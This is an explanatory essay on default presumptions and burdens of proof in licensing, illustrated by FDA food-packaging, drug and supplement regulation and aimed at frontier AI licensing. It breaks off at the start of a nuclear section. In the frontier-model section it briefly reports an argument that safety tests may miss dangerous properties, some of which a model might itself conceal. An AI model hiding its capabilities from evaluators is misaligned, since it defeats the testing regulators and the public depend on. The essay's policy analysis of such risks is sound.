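# Default Presumptions and the Burden of Proof in Licensing Frontier AI Models

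## What a default and a burden of proof do in licensing

A licensing system requires people to apply to a regulator before they sell a product or begin an activity that could do serious harm. Governments license medicines, nuclear reactors, pesticides and some exports this way, and some have begun to apply similar rules to advanced AI models. Every such system needs rules for cases where the facts are unclear. A default presumption is the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive or the regulator does not act. The burden of proof determines who has to supply the evidence and who loses if it fails to convince. Either rule can determine whether a product reaches the public.

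### One application under two systems

American food packaging allows an unusually clean comparison of approval and notification systems, because the same applications moved from one to the other. The linings of cans and greaseproof coatings on wrappers can migrate into food, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews their safety. Until 2000 companies mostly filed petitions under an approval system, in which a product may not be released until the regulator approves it. Congress had meanwhile created a notification system, in which a company may release its product after giving notice unless the regulator objects. Between October 1999 and the end of 2000 the agency and the packaging industry converted 58 pending petitions into notifications, according to FDA's *Food Additives* (2002), the rule that set out the new procedure.

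Suppose one of those 58 is a coating for paper wrappers, and the toxicologists still cannot decide whether it is safe. Under a petition, the coating stays off the market, because the *Food additives* section of the U.S. Code treats an additive as unsafe unless a regulation or exemption covers it, and FDA may not issue the regulation if the data fail to establish safety (text from OpenJurist). Under a notification, the agency wrote, "No action is required by FDA", and the same coating can go on sale once 120 days have passed without an objection.

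The conversion changed only what happens if FDA does not finish its review in time. The company still has the burden of showing safety to the same standard FDA applies to direct food additives, with comparable data. If FDA finishes in time and finds the case unproven, it can object and keep the coating off the market.

In practice FDA used the 120 days to review notifications. GAO's *Food Safety* (2022), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports what happened to 924 notifications from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 489 had no deficiencies and took effect. Companies amended another 214, which then took effect, and withdrew 212; FDA refused to accept nine. Companies later resubmitted 132 of the withdrawn notifications, and 109 of those took effect. So a rule that favours the applicant when the regulator is silent can still leave the regulator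 with leverage, because a company facing an objection will often withdraw its notification and fix the problems. But FDA officials told GAO that they put the 120-day reviews ahead of re-examining substances already on sale because of the deadline, not because of any concern about safety.

### Silence, burdens and standards

A silence rule is a legal rule that determines what happens to an application if the regulator misses its deadline or gives no answer. ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, distinguishes a negative model, in which silence counts as refusal, from a positive one, in which it counts as approval. Most countries use both. The European Union's 2006 directive on services made the positive model the norm for permits to set up a service business, with exceptions for overriding reasons of public interest.

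De Graaf and Hoogstra (2013) argue in *Silence is Golden?* that tacit approval, where silence counts as granting the license, may sacrifice the interest for which lawmakers created the license, since nobody has weighed it. They also find the directive nearly circular, because a country may keep a licensing scheme only if an overriding public interest justifies it, and the same justification can exempt the scheme from tacit approval. Spain adopted silence-as-consent in the 1990s but made so many exceptions that silence more often meant refusal. An applicant can at least challenge a deemed refusal in court.

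American food petitions fitted neither model. Congress gave FDA at most 180 days to decide, but an FDA official called that limit "a target", and a petition stayed open if FDA missed it. By June 1995, 295 petitions were pending, a few of them from the 1970s, according to the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The FDA Food Additive Review Process* (1995). Seventy-five of these were voluntary filings for substances that needed no approval, so not all of the 295 were keeping a product off the market. Applicants who did need approval were in effect refused while they waited, but had no decision to appeal.

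Lawyers have used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to supply the evidence on which a decision is made. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The burden of persuasion can change the outcome of a case, as it did in the dispute that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). Brian Schaffer's parents challenged the education plan that a Maryland school district had offered their son, who had learning disabilities. An administrative law judge held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion and ruled for the district. After a federal court placed the burden on the district, the administrative law judge reconsidered, found the evidence in balance, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents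 because they were the side seeking relief.

In hearings before federal agencies, the *Administrative Procedure Act* provides that "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless another statute says otherwise. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that this means the burden of persuasion. The Labor Department had been awarding benefits to injured workers whenever the evidence was evenly balanced, under its "true doubt" rule. The Court struck down the rule because the worker claiming benefits is the proponent and therefore bears that burden.

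A company asking for a license is a proponent too, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on the burden of proof names the applicant expressly. The burden of production, by contrast, can pass back and forth during a hearing. According to the Senate report on the Act, which the Court quoted, an applicant for a license may have to present enough evidence to make an initial case, after which the agency may not "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence". Under the same wording, an agency that wants to revoke a license becomes the proponent and would ordinarily have to do the persuading. The burden of persuasion may therefore move from the company to the regulator once a model is released.

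Congress can assign the burden of proof however it likes. According to an appendix from the National Academies Press, the original federal food law required FDA to prove an added substance harmful, and FDA might not even learn that the substance was in use because companies didn't have to notify it in advance. Congress reversed this for food additives in 1958. It had begun a similar shift for drugs in 1938 and took it further in 1962.

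The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. In ordinary agency hearings, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. For food additives, it is a "reasonable certainty" among competent scientists that the substance is not harmful when used as intended, which is stricter but stops short of absolute proof. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) treats a standard of proof as a probability threshold. The court accepts a claim once its probability passes some percentage T, and we can then ask what T should be.

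### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a product brings a benefit B if it is safe and does harm H if it is not. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, and let refusal bring neither benefit nor harm. Approval is then worth, on average,

(1 − p) × B − p × H

and this is positive when

p < B / (B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Approval is worth about +0.5 at p = 0.5%, zero at 1%, and −4 at 5%. The corresponding standard of proof is that the regulator should be 99% sure the product is safe. A "more likely than not" standard would be reckless here, although it is right when B and H are equal.

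Suppose testing can only narrow p to between 0.5% and 5%. If the developer has to show that p is below 1%, it can't, because p could be as high as 5%, and the product stays off the market. If the regulator has to show that p is above 1%, it can't either, because p could be as low as 0.5%, and the product is released. The evidence and the threshold are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the default.

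It does so only because the range straddles the threshold. With the same test results and other values of H, the default has nothing to do:

| Harm H (with B = 1) | Threshold | If the developer must show p is below it | If the regulator must show p is above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | Release | Release |
| 99 | 1% | No release | Release |
| 999 | 0.1% | No release | No release |

In the Schaffer case, the Supreme Court played down the importance of the burden of proof, remarking that very few cases end with the evidence in balance. That is probably right for school hearings, where the burden decides a case only if the evidence is split exactly 50-50. In licensing, the burden decides every case that falls within the tests' margin of uncertainty, which can be wide for a new technology.

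A single decision-maker who is unsure of p but trusts the weights they attach to its possible values needs no default. They can take the weighted average and compare it with 1%. If the only candidates are 0.5% and 5%, they should approve if the weight on 0.5% is more than eight-ninths. But a company and a regulator will dispute the weights, and a regulator who misses a deadline has supplied none, so someone still has to write a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. Wrongly refusing when p is 0.5% forgoes 0.5, while wrongly releasing when p is 5% loses 4, eight times as much. On these numbers refusal is the safer default, but the numbers are invented, and three facts about the world can change them considerably.

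### Recall, delay and access to evidence

*Whether release can be reversed.* If a recall would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, H falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. The whole tested range is then below the threshold, so release is right whoever carries the burden. But recalls are slower in practice than in theory. In spring 2020 FDA scientists published findings that raised questions about certain short-chain PFAS, persistent chemicals used to greaseproof food packaging. GAO reported that in July manufacturers agreed to phase out sales for this use over three years beginning in January 2021, and that existing stocks could take up to 18 more months to clear. The process could therefore last until mid-2025, even with the manufacturers' cooperation.

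The law can cause further delay. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of American licensing law, warns that a court may require a hearing before the government revokes a license for an AI model, though it argues that courts would probably let the government act first in an emergency. The form of release also matters, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot retrieve one whose files anyone may download.

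The threshold above treats refusal as final, but a regulator often says "not yet". Suppose that waiting loses a tenth of the benefit and then reveals for certain whether the product is safe. Releasing now beats waiting only if p is below 0.1 / (0.1 + 99), about 0.1%. There is therefore a strong argument for holding a product back when delay yields information and loses little of the benefit, but delay that yields no information only reduces the benefit. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight used the sweetener sucralose as an example of delay. Its maker petitioned FDA in February 1987, Canada approved it in 1991 and Australia in 1993, and in December 1995 the American petition was still open. Several companies told the committee's staff that they had given up research on promising additives because of such waits.

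Industry representatives proposed a remedy that would have changed both the default and the burden of proof. An independent scientific panel would assess each additive, and if FDA missed its deadline, a favourable recommendation would take effect automatically. FDA would bear the burden of rebutting it. Delay did cause harm, but this kind of deadline would have shifted the risk of understaffing at FDA from the companies to the people eating the food.

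Hay and Spier ask which side should have to produce evidence if the aim is to keep the cost of proof down. (They call this duty the "burden of proof", but it is the burden of production.) They multiply each side's cost of proving its case by the probability that its case is true, and assign the duty to the side with the smaller product. This is usually, but not always, the side with easier access to the evidence. Suppose one product in ten is dangerous, a regulator would spend 20 to prove danger, and a developer would spend 4 to prove safety. The expected cost is 2 if the regulator has the duty and 3.6 if the developer does, because the developer would have to prove its case nine times out of ten.

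The model, though, assumes that both sides have access to the evidence and know what it contains, and it leaves out the harm from a wrong decision. Regulators often lack that access. GAO found that FDA has no specific power to compel companies to provide safety data on packaging substances already in use. A company has an incentive to supply data while it is seeking approval, but loses that incentive after release.

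American courts recognise, with many qualifications, a principle that nobody should have to prove facts peculiarly within an opponent's knowledge. It did not help the parents in the Schaffer case, because the law already gave them access to the school's records and an independent evaluation at public expense. Congress went further for patents on manufacturing processes. Once a patent holder makes a threshold showing, the accused manufacturer has to prove that it used a different process. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) argues for the same treatment in copyright disputes over AI training, because the developer holds the records of how a model was trained. Access rights and a shifted burden can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a regulator with neither is at a serious disadvantage.

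### Why frontier models raise the question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Releasing it means making it available outside the company that built it; use inside the company is called internal deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024) records proposals by politicians and company executives to license such releases. Each of the difficulties above is more severe for these models. A packaging notification describes one substance and one intended use, so a toxicologist can estimate how much people will swallow, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. The possible harm is large and disputed, the benefits of early release may also be large, and the developer knows far more about the model than any outsider.

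*Shifting the burden of proof* objects to a norm it found among people who test models for danger, under which a model counts as safe if the testers find nothing. It argues that developers should instead have to prove safety to a government body, because the worst outcomes outweigh the gains from earlier release, tests may miss dangerous properties (some of which a model might itself conceal), and developers have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors. These are good reasons for giving developers the burden of production. Giving them the burden of persuasion is harder to justify, because a duty to prove safety works as a ban if nobody knows what would count as proof. The essay concedes in a note that researchers could not yet say concretely what evidence would establish safety beyond reasonable doubt. It favors caution until they can, which is coherent but makes the standard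 of proof at least as important as who has to meet it.

The same questions therefore apply to a license for a drug, a reactor, an export or an AI model:

- What happens if the regulator says nothing?
- Who has to produce the evidence, and who loses if it is evenly balanced?
- How strong does the evidence have to be?
- How did the default change under commercial and other pressure, whether or not anyone rewrote the law?
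- What measured effect did the change have?

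## Drugs and dietary supplements

American drug law has had three defaults since 1906. At first a company could sell a medicine until the government proved in court that the medicine broke the law. From 1938 a new drug could go on sale if FDA did not object within 60 days, and since 1962 it has needed FDA's approval. Congress made both changes after poisonings. Much of the later pressure, from companies, patients and FDA's own leaders, has been to loosen the requirements, and in 1994 Congress put dietary supplements under a rule much like that of 1906.

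### From seizure to approval

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded medicines from interstate commerce. Companies did not have to give the government any evidence before selling a medicine. Officials had to find a bad product, test it and persuade a court, so they carried both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act covered false statements about a medicine's contents but not false promises of a cure. Congress banned fraudulent promises of a cure the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud, so someone who sincerely believed in a useless remedy could go on selling it.

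In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it without a safety test. More than 100 people died. No law required a test, and the FDA seized the stock on the legal ground that the company had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it did not.

Congress responded in 1938 with a notification system. A company had to file evidence that its drug was safe, and the application took effect unless FDA rejected it within 60 days, as Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). This moved the burden of production to the company, but FDA inaction still favoured the company. FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked, but it considered effectiveness anyway for lifesaving drugs, because a dangerous drug may be worth taking if it keeps the patient alive.

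The sedative thalidomide tested this system. Its American distributor applied in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, thought the evidence inadequate. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete and asked for more data, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The application was still open in late 1961, when European doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. FDA had not rejected thalidomide by then, though people often say it had (Cato Institute, 2024), and the agency might well have approved it eventually. Seidman credits the outcome to luck and a degree of dedication that "any system would be unwise to assume as typical".

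The default kept the drug off the American market, but the drug still caused harm through testing, because the 1938 Act exempted experimental use. The company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reportedly pregnant. Doctors had no legal duty to say that the drug was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken tablets from American sources.

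The amendments of 1962 closed that gap by requiring a plan for human trials and the consent of the people in them. They also repealed automatic approval and required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. The statute defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Because "investigations" is plural, FDA generally asked for two successful trials.

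The company now had to persuade FDA, and if FDA did not respond, the drug stayed off the market. Companies also submitted far more evidence. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for one in 1958, and about 72,000 for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968. One skeptical official could also hold up a whole class of drugs. FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff told Seidman this was because of a single person with the power to block them.

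Even so, two drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute believe the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the animal tests of the time would probably have missed the danger. A company can meet its burden of proof and still sell a harmful product if nobody has devised a test that detects the harm.

### What the 1962 change cost

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate in 1973. He modeled how the number of new drugs had followed growth in demand between 1948 and 1962, projected the model forward, and attributed the whole shortfall after 1962 to the amendments. He estimated that they cut the number of new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) from 41 a year to 16. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that American introductions fell by 54% relative to British ones.

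Peltzman found no sign that the fall in new drugs came from screening out useless ones, which might have been what Congress wanted. Experts rated under a tenth of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962, and the newer drugs held their sales over time no better than the older ones had. He estimated that consumers gained about $100 million a year by wasting less on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information and about $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

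FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before the amendments and that the number of truly important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that an unpublished version of FDA's own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, reviewed the drugs sold in Britain but not in the United States and concluded that most should have been available. In 1974 the head of FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials.

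Peltzman's measure of value is easier to attack. He inferred a drug's worth from how much of it people bought, but doctors, not patients, choose prescription drugs, and they relied heavily on information from manufacturers. If doctors went on prescribing a useless drug for years, his method would count the drug as a benefit.

His claim that the law caused the whole shortfall is also doubtful. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), list other possible causes: researchers may have used up the easy discoveries, thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, and toxicology had become more expensive. They compared the United States with Britain, where these causes also applied but the government did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell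 about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Their regressions, which attribute none of the British decline to regulation, suggest that the 1962 amendments multiplied the cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase.

The amendments probably reduced the supply of new drugs substantially, though by less than Peltzman thought. Neither estimate isolates the effect of the default. Congress changed the silence rule, the standard of proof and the control of human trials at once, and it could have required proof of effectiveness while keeping a deadline. The estimates also include little of the value of the evidence itself. In Carpenter's *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the central feature of drug approval is that a regulator with a veto can set a higher bar than the company would set for itself,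 so the company runs experiments it would otherwise skip. The value of those experiments depends on how useful the results are to everyone else.

### Deadlines without automatic approval

By the 1980s critics complained more about how long FDA took to approve drugs than about its refusals. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let FDA charge companies for reviews in return for a promise to meet deadlines, which are now ten months for most drugs and six for the most urgent. Congress did not restore automatic approval, so a drug stays off the market if FDA misses its deadline. But FDA's authority to collect the fees expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has linked renewal to the agency's record on deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fees made up about half of the $680 million that FDA expected to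 spend on new drug reviews in 2008, so missing deadlines puts a large part of its review budget at risk.

Review times did fall, from an average of 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether reviews also got worse by comparing new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all other new drugs approved since the deadlines began. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a company later withdrawing them for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 20.5). The intervals are wide because few drugs had either problem.

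FDA could not reproduce the figures. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but pointed out that FDA's records also omitted many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected numbers. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had one of the two problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The odds ratio is about 3.4, down from about 5.3 with the original percentages. If the deadlines caused the entire difference, they account for only about nine drugs with these problems in 13 years. But the near-deadline group included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

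The deadlines may not have caused the difference, since difficult drugs take longer to review and so may end up near the deadline. Fierce Pharma reported in *On-deadline drug data disputed* that Douglas Throckmorton, FDA's deputy drug director, said the vast majority of approvals come at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, then FDA's drug chief, told reporters that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready.

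Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the study with a longer period, more measures of harm and a comparison of matched drugs. They found the same pattern, and suggest that warnings and labels, which reviewers settle last, suffer when time runs short. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, object that this analysis too contains errors and omits obvious confounding variables. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the first study. There is hardly any doubt that approvals bunch before deadlines, since FDA says so itself, but the effect on safety is plausible and still unsettled.

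The deadlines could have been worthwhile even if they made some decisions worse. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the 1992 reforms brought patients and companies large gains with very little loss of safety, a result that Mulligan cites with approval. The fees create another problem. In reviewing calls for an "FDA for AI", the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that companies gain leverage over the agency that reviews them when it has to account to them for its budget.

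### Patients and accelerated approval

For most of the FDA's history, politicians noticed the agency's mistakes only when it approved a drug it should have refused. People who died waiting for a treatment usually did not know it existed. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, said he could not find a single congressional hearing about the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it should have refused were too frequent to count.

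In October 1988, about a thousand demonstrators organised by the AIDS activist group ACT UP surrounded FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They argued that a finished trial could not protect patients who would die before it ended. Many had studied the science closely, and FDA and the trial researchers began to consult them. Activists sometimes wanted more evidence before approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged FDA not to rush the HIV drug saquinavir to market without a large trial, because it feared that patients would never learn whether the drug helped.

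The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992. It lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood count or tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and test for the benefit itself afterwards. This is a conditional approval, given before all the required evidence is in, on a promise to supply the rest later. Often a single main trial is enough, as BioSpace notes in *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Accelerated approval worked well for HIV drugs because the surrogates proved to be good predictors of benefit and the later trials finished quickly.

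The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how the bargain can fail. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identical trials of about 1,600 people each and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of the patients on the high dose, mostly without symptoms.

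The ordinary question was whether Biogen had shown that the drug slowed decline. Biogen had the burden of persuasion, and the evidence conflicted. In November 2020, FDA's outside advisers voted on whether the favourable trial could serve as primary evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. FDA's own statistical reviewer also opposed approval. The Alzheimer's Association, a patients' charity that received some of its funding from Biogen, campaigned for approval, as did many families who had no other treatment.

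In June 2021 FDA approved aducanumab on the same two trials, with no new results, because it had changed what Biogen had to prove. Both trials had shown that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and FDA decided that this was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. FDA had told its advisers that it was not using the drug's effect on amyloid as a surrogate, so they had not considered it as one. Three of them resigned after the approval.

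Biogen had until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. It priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay except for patients in trials. Few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the confirmatory trial without answering the question that FDA had put off in 2021.

Removing a drug that fails its later test can also take years. FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011 based on a surrogate endpoint. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, the company contested withdrawal, and FDA revoked the approval in April 2023. A few months earlier, Congress had authorized FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and had given it a quicker procedure for withdrawal. Both changes keep early access and make companies' promises to complete confirmatory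 trials easier to enforce.

### Matching the test to the disease

A drug trial can pass a drug that doesn't work or fail one that does. The conventional test limits the chance of the first error to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the patients' argument in mathematical form in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculating what the limit should be if the aim is to minimise the total expected harm to patients.

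Their model needs a cost for each error. Failing a good drug leaves people with the disease, so its cost per patient is the severity of the disease, s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

s = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

The formula gives more weight to a year lived with a disability when the disability is more severe. The severity score, s, is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which doctors can usually treat. Approving an ineffective drug exposes people to side effects without helping them. Applying the same formula to American data on the harm of medical treatment gives this harm a value of 0.07 for every disease.

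Let q be the probability, after the trial, that the drug is useless. The threshold from the earlier licensing example applies, with s as the benefit and 0.07 as the harm, so approval is the better choice when

q < s / (s + 0.07).

The regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug unless it is at least 91% (0.71/0.78) sure that the drug is useless. For prostate cancer the threshold is 42%. The model starts from even odds that a drug works, so if the trial left those odds unchanged, the regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug but not a prostate cancer drug. In effect, who carries the burden of persuasion depends on the severity of the disease.

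The model then chooses the size of the trial and the passing mark together. A larger trial makes both errors rarer, but it gives more people a drug that may be useless and delays a good drug for everyone else. These results come from the working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), except for the third column, which applies the formula above to their severity figures:

| Disease | Severity | Approve if chance that drug is useless is below | Best limit on passing a useless drug | Patients per arm |
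|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 91% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 88% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 72% | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 63% | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 42% | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 42% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives optimal significance thresholds of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. On these figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for several common ones. The optimal pancreatic cancer trial in the model has more than 2,000 patients, so the results don't support small trials.

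If FDA approved any drug that succeeded in one of two trials, as aducanumab did, a useless drug would be approved about 4.9% of the time, close to the model's 5.1% in the Alzheimer's row. But the evidence for aducanumab was weaker than this comparison implies, because both of its trials had stopped early and the favourable result came from a later analysis.

The results depend heavily on the share of candidate drugs that work. If half the candidates worked, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed the lenient test would be useless. If only one in five worked, the same test would give 53%. A lenient test could itself lower the share that work, since companies would have more reason to submit weak candidates. The model omits this effect, as well as price and any harm done when a useless drug draws patients away from trials of better ones. The exact percentages are therefore not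 very reliable. The ranking of diseases is more reliable, and it supports the patients' groups because it makes a single standard of proof for every disease hard to defend.

FDA has been cautious about varying the limit. Its January 2026 guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, lists calibrating to the usual error rate as its first approach, according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

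### Vouchers and the single trial

In June 2025 FDA announced national priority vouchers, promising holders a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The vouchers go to companies whose products serve what the agency calls national priorities, including making drugs in the United States. FDA may take longer if an application is incomplete or the trial results are ambiguous, so an unclear case still does not end in approval. The deadline studies give some reason to worry about such short reviews, but they compared drugs by how close to the deadline FDA approved them and did not test deadlines this short. The criteria are a separate concern, because where a company makes its drug has no bearing on whether the drug works.

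FDA then changed a default that applies to nearly every company. On 18 February 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval. BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that the confirmatory evidence can come from research on how the drug works, from related diseases or from animals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) notes that the change covers common diseases as well as rare ones. It also describes draft guidance, issued five days later, on therapies tailored to individual patients.

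To see the effect of a second trial, suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that each trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't.

| | Effective drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Two trials | 162 | 0.5 | 0.3% |

The second trial keeps out about 20 useless drugs but also loses 18 good ones, and it takes additional time and money. That is a terrible trade for pancreatic cancer but may be a good one for diabetes. Isakov and colleagues' results favour relaxing the rule for some diseases and tightening it for others, whereas the new default relaxes it for all. Good confirmatory evidence would narrow the gap between the two rows, but no general estimate of the effect is possible because such evidence could be anything from a well-understood mechanism to a study in mice.

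The practical effect may be modest. Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains, and many recent drugs, especially for cancer, had reached the market that way. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) doubts that Makary's predicted "surge" in drug development will come, and the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* complains that he and Prasad cited no evidence for it. But changing the default will presumably shift the burden of making the case from companies that want to rely on one trial to reviewers who want a second.

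FDA made the change in a journal article, without a new statute, and a later commissioner could reverse it just as easily. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The law still requires "substantial evidence", but in practice that now means one trial instead of two. This is erosion, the weakening of a default in practice whether or not the text of the law changes, although Congress had made this possible 29 years earlier.

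### Supplements and the ban on ephedra

The same agency works under almost the opposite rule for vitamins, herbs and other dietary supplements. In the early 1990s, FDA was trying to regulate some of them as food additives, which would have required manufacturers to prove safety before sale. Supplement companies and their customers sent Congress large numbers of letters opposing this. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 exempted supplement ingredients from the additive rules and let companies sell them without approval. To remove one, FDA generally has to show that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests. In court, "the United States shall bear the burden of proof on each element", and the judge decides the matter without deferring to the agency.

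Companies must generally give FDA 75 days' notice before selling a dietary ingredient new to the market since October 1994, but they do not need its approval. Under these rules, the supplement market grew from about 4,000 products in 1994 to between 50,000 and 80,000 by 2019, according to an estimate that year by FDA's commissioner.

Ephedra, a plant that contains the stimulant ephedrine, was already on sale for weight loss and energy in 1994. FDA soon began to receive reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users, and in June 1997 it proposed to limit the dose and require warnings. GAO reviewed the proposal in 1999 and agreed that the reports were worrying, but found that FDA had based its dose limit on very few of them. FDA withdrew most of the proposal the following year.

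The drug rules would have required a company to run trials before selling ephedra. The 1994 Act instead left FDA to make its case from whatever injury reports it happened to receive, which often did not record how much the person had taken, and FDA could not order anyone to run a trial. The industry had the best records. Metabolife, the leading seller, had told FDA that it knew of no reports of harm from its customers, but the files it handed over in 2002, during a criminal investigation, contained more than 14,000 health complaints. Congress did not require supplement makers to report serious injuries until 2006.

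In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke at spring training after taking ephedra. Shortly afterwards the research organisation RAND published a government-commissioned review of the existing trials. During the trials, people taking ephedra lost about a kilogram a month more than people taking a placebo, but ephedra also multiplied the odds of palpitations and of psychiatric and stomach problems by two to three. The trials were too small to measure the risk of rare events such as strokes. In February 2004 FDA announced its first ban on a supplement under the 1994 Act, and the ban took effect that April.

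Nutraceutical, a manufacturer, sued, and the main issue was the burden of proof. FDA had reasoned that the risk was unreasonable because the benefits were so small. A federal judge in Utah ruled in 2005 that weighing benefits forced companies to prove that their products were useful, which Congress had not required, and that FDA had no adequate proof of harm at doses of 10 milligrams a day or less. The appeals court reversed this in 2006, holding that FDA had to consider benefits to judge whether a risk was unreasonable and that it had met its burden for every dose. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007, almost ten years after FDA first proposed to limit the dose.

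## Nuclear reactors

Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without a license, and an application is not approved automatically if the regulator misses a deadline. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set this default, and Congress set a similar one for new drugs eight years later. For two decades, the agency that licensed reactors also promoted nuclear power, and it granted licenses readily. More recently, critics have usually complained that its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), grants them too slowly. Congress in 2024 and President Trump in 2025 ordered the NRC to speed up.

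### What the applicant has to prove

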